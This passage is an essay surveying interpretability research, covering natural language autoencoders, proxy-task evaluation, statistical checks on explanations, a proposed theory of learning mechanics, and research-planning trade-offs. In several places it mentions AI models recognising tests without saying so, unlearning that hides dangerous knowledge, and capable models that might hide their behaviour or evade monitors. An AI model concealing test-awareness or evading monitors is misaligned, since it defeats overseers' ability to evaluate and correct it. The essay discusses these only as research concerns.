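*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a translator. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The tool found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported these findings. However, training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

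*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and that the translator may invent the thoughts it reports. It also argues that judging interpretability by task scores favors methods that beat the simplest alternative, which may not be the methods that give understanding. The neuron research could suffer from being judged this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that looked only at those scores would choose the classifier, even though the same neurons also helped the two researchers show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

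Proxy tasks can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* criticizes the DeepMind team for giving no procedure for detecting this. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 episode shows the danger, since the alignment tests were themselves a proxy. People noticed the failure because a score of 0% was suspicious, but they might have accepted a fall to 3%.

### Choosing by statistical tests

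Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, give it a margin of error, and test it against rival explanations. In their demonstration, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% threshold, as expected, because about five in every 100 unrelated patterns will pass by chance. A standard correction removes these chance correlations.

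A probe trained on the same random network also predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance, because words such as "awful" reveal the opinion and traces of them survive in the random activations. The correction does not solve this problem, so the trained network should be compared with a random one rather than with chance. When Méloux and colleagues make this comparison for probes, some findings disappear and others shrink considerably. They also suggest comparing the trained network with partly trained networks, or with networks in which only one block has random weights.

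Such checks would not settle every dispute, because several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well. If every French text in a collection contains accented letters, a probe for French may detect accents instead. Experiments that switch parts off can miss parts that matter. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both reveals the mistake, but a large network has far too many combinations to test them all.

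Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. This would make claims from different frameworks easier to compare. For example, researchers could test whether a topological claim or a claim about neurons better predicts the effect of the same intervention. But the proposal works best for explanations that already exist, and is little help in deciding whether to work for another five years on a framework without results.

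### A physics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks is emerging, and they called it "learning mechanics". They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, by which they mean explicit about where it breaks down. They expect it to describe broad averages instead of every weight, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature.

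One of their examples, the "edge of stability", shows the kind of result they have in mind. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction looks like ½sw², where s is the curvature. A training step of size η then gives

new w = (1 − ηs) × old w.

If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots by more than the last, as an overcorrecting controller does. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it while training continues. With a step size of 0.01, it settles near 200. Anyone can check this value, and the same relationship holds for many different networks.

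The seven desiderata include two of the signs from the historical cases, novel prediction and stated limits. They do not include comparisons with random data or simpler methods, though a theory that predicts exact numbers needs these less. A theory could meet most of the desiderata and still not explain what any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues accept this, and want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and interpretability to be its biology, with each supporting the other. Biologists discovered a great deal about cells before physics could help them much, so interpretability researchers have no reason to wait for the theory.

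### The difficulty of judging research in advance

All these approaches require someone to guess which research will succeed, and experts in this field have already guessed wrong. Google DeepMind's team expected more from sparse autoencoders than they delivered. Cammarata, like many others, was convinced by evidence for superposition that he now thinks they misread. Judging a whole framework is probably harder than predicting the result of one experiment, because its results may be years away.

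This makes an 18-month test risky as a rule for the whole field. After 18 months, sound mathematics that needs five years looks the same as mathematics that will never help. The question of how many layers a ReLU network needs, for example, took five years to settle. Richard Ngo made a similar point in a comment responding to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, saying that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that curiosity also drove the AI research that created the present risks.

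Waiting for a theory also has drawbacks, because companies are already using models that misbehave, and investigators have to respond to incidents before the theory is ready. Engineers may also have moved on by the time a slow theory arrives, as happened with tropical geometry when language models stopped using ReLU. A company responsible for such models has good reason to put most of its interpretability staff on problems it can solve soon. Universities and public funders have less reason to do this because they don't have release deadlines. If they copy the companies' priorities, few institutions will be left to support mathematics that takes a long time to develop.

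### Who still wants full understanding?

Many researchers still pursue the older goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimated in 2025 that 100 to 200 people worked on this full time, among them Bushnaq and Olah. The review classes their work as aimed at the worst case, such as a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. A monitor that performs well on known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind, and a capable model might learn to evade it. Understanding the whole mechanism would reduce the need to know in advance what to look for.

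In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) thinks the field lacks clear concepts. For example, researchers often talk about circuits inside a network but have no agreed way to say where one circuit ends and another begins. Better tools will not fix that, and a team planning only 18 months ahead is unlikely to work on it.

Cammarata argues that the goal has come closer. If neurons are mostly legible, researchers can study the network itself instead of an autoencoder's imperfect copy, and AI agents can run the thousands of small experiments that this requires. Judging by inneratom-ai's numbers, researchers will need a great many agents. testingthewaters proposes a test that would show whether the effort is worthwhile. Researchers would give a model an unfamiliar prompt and check whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt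 does.
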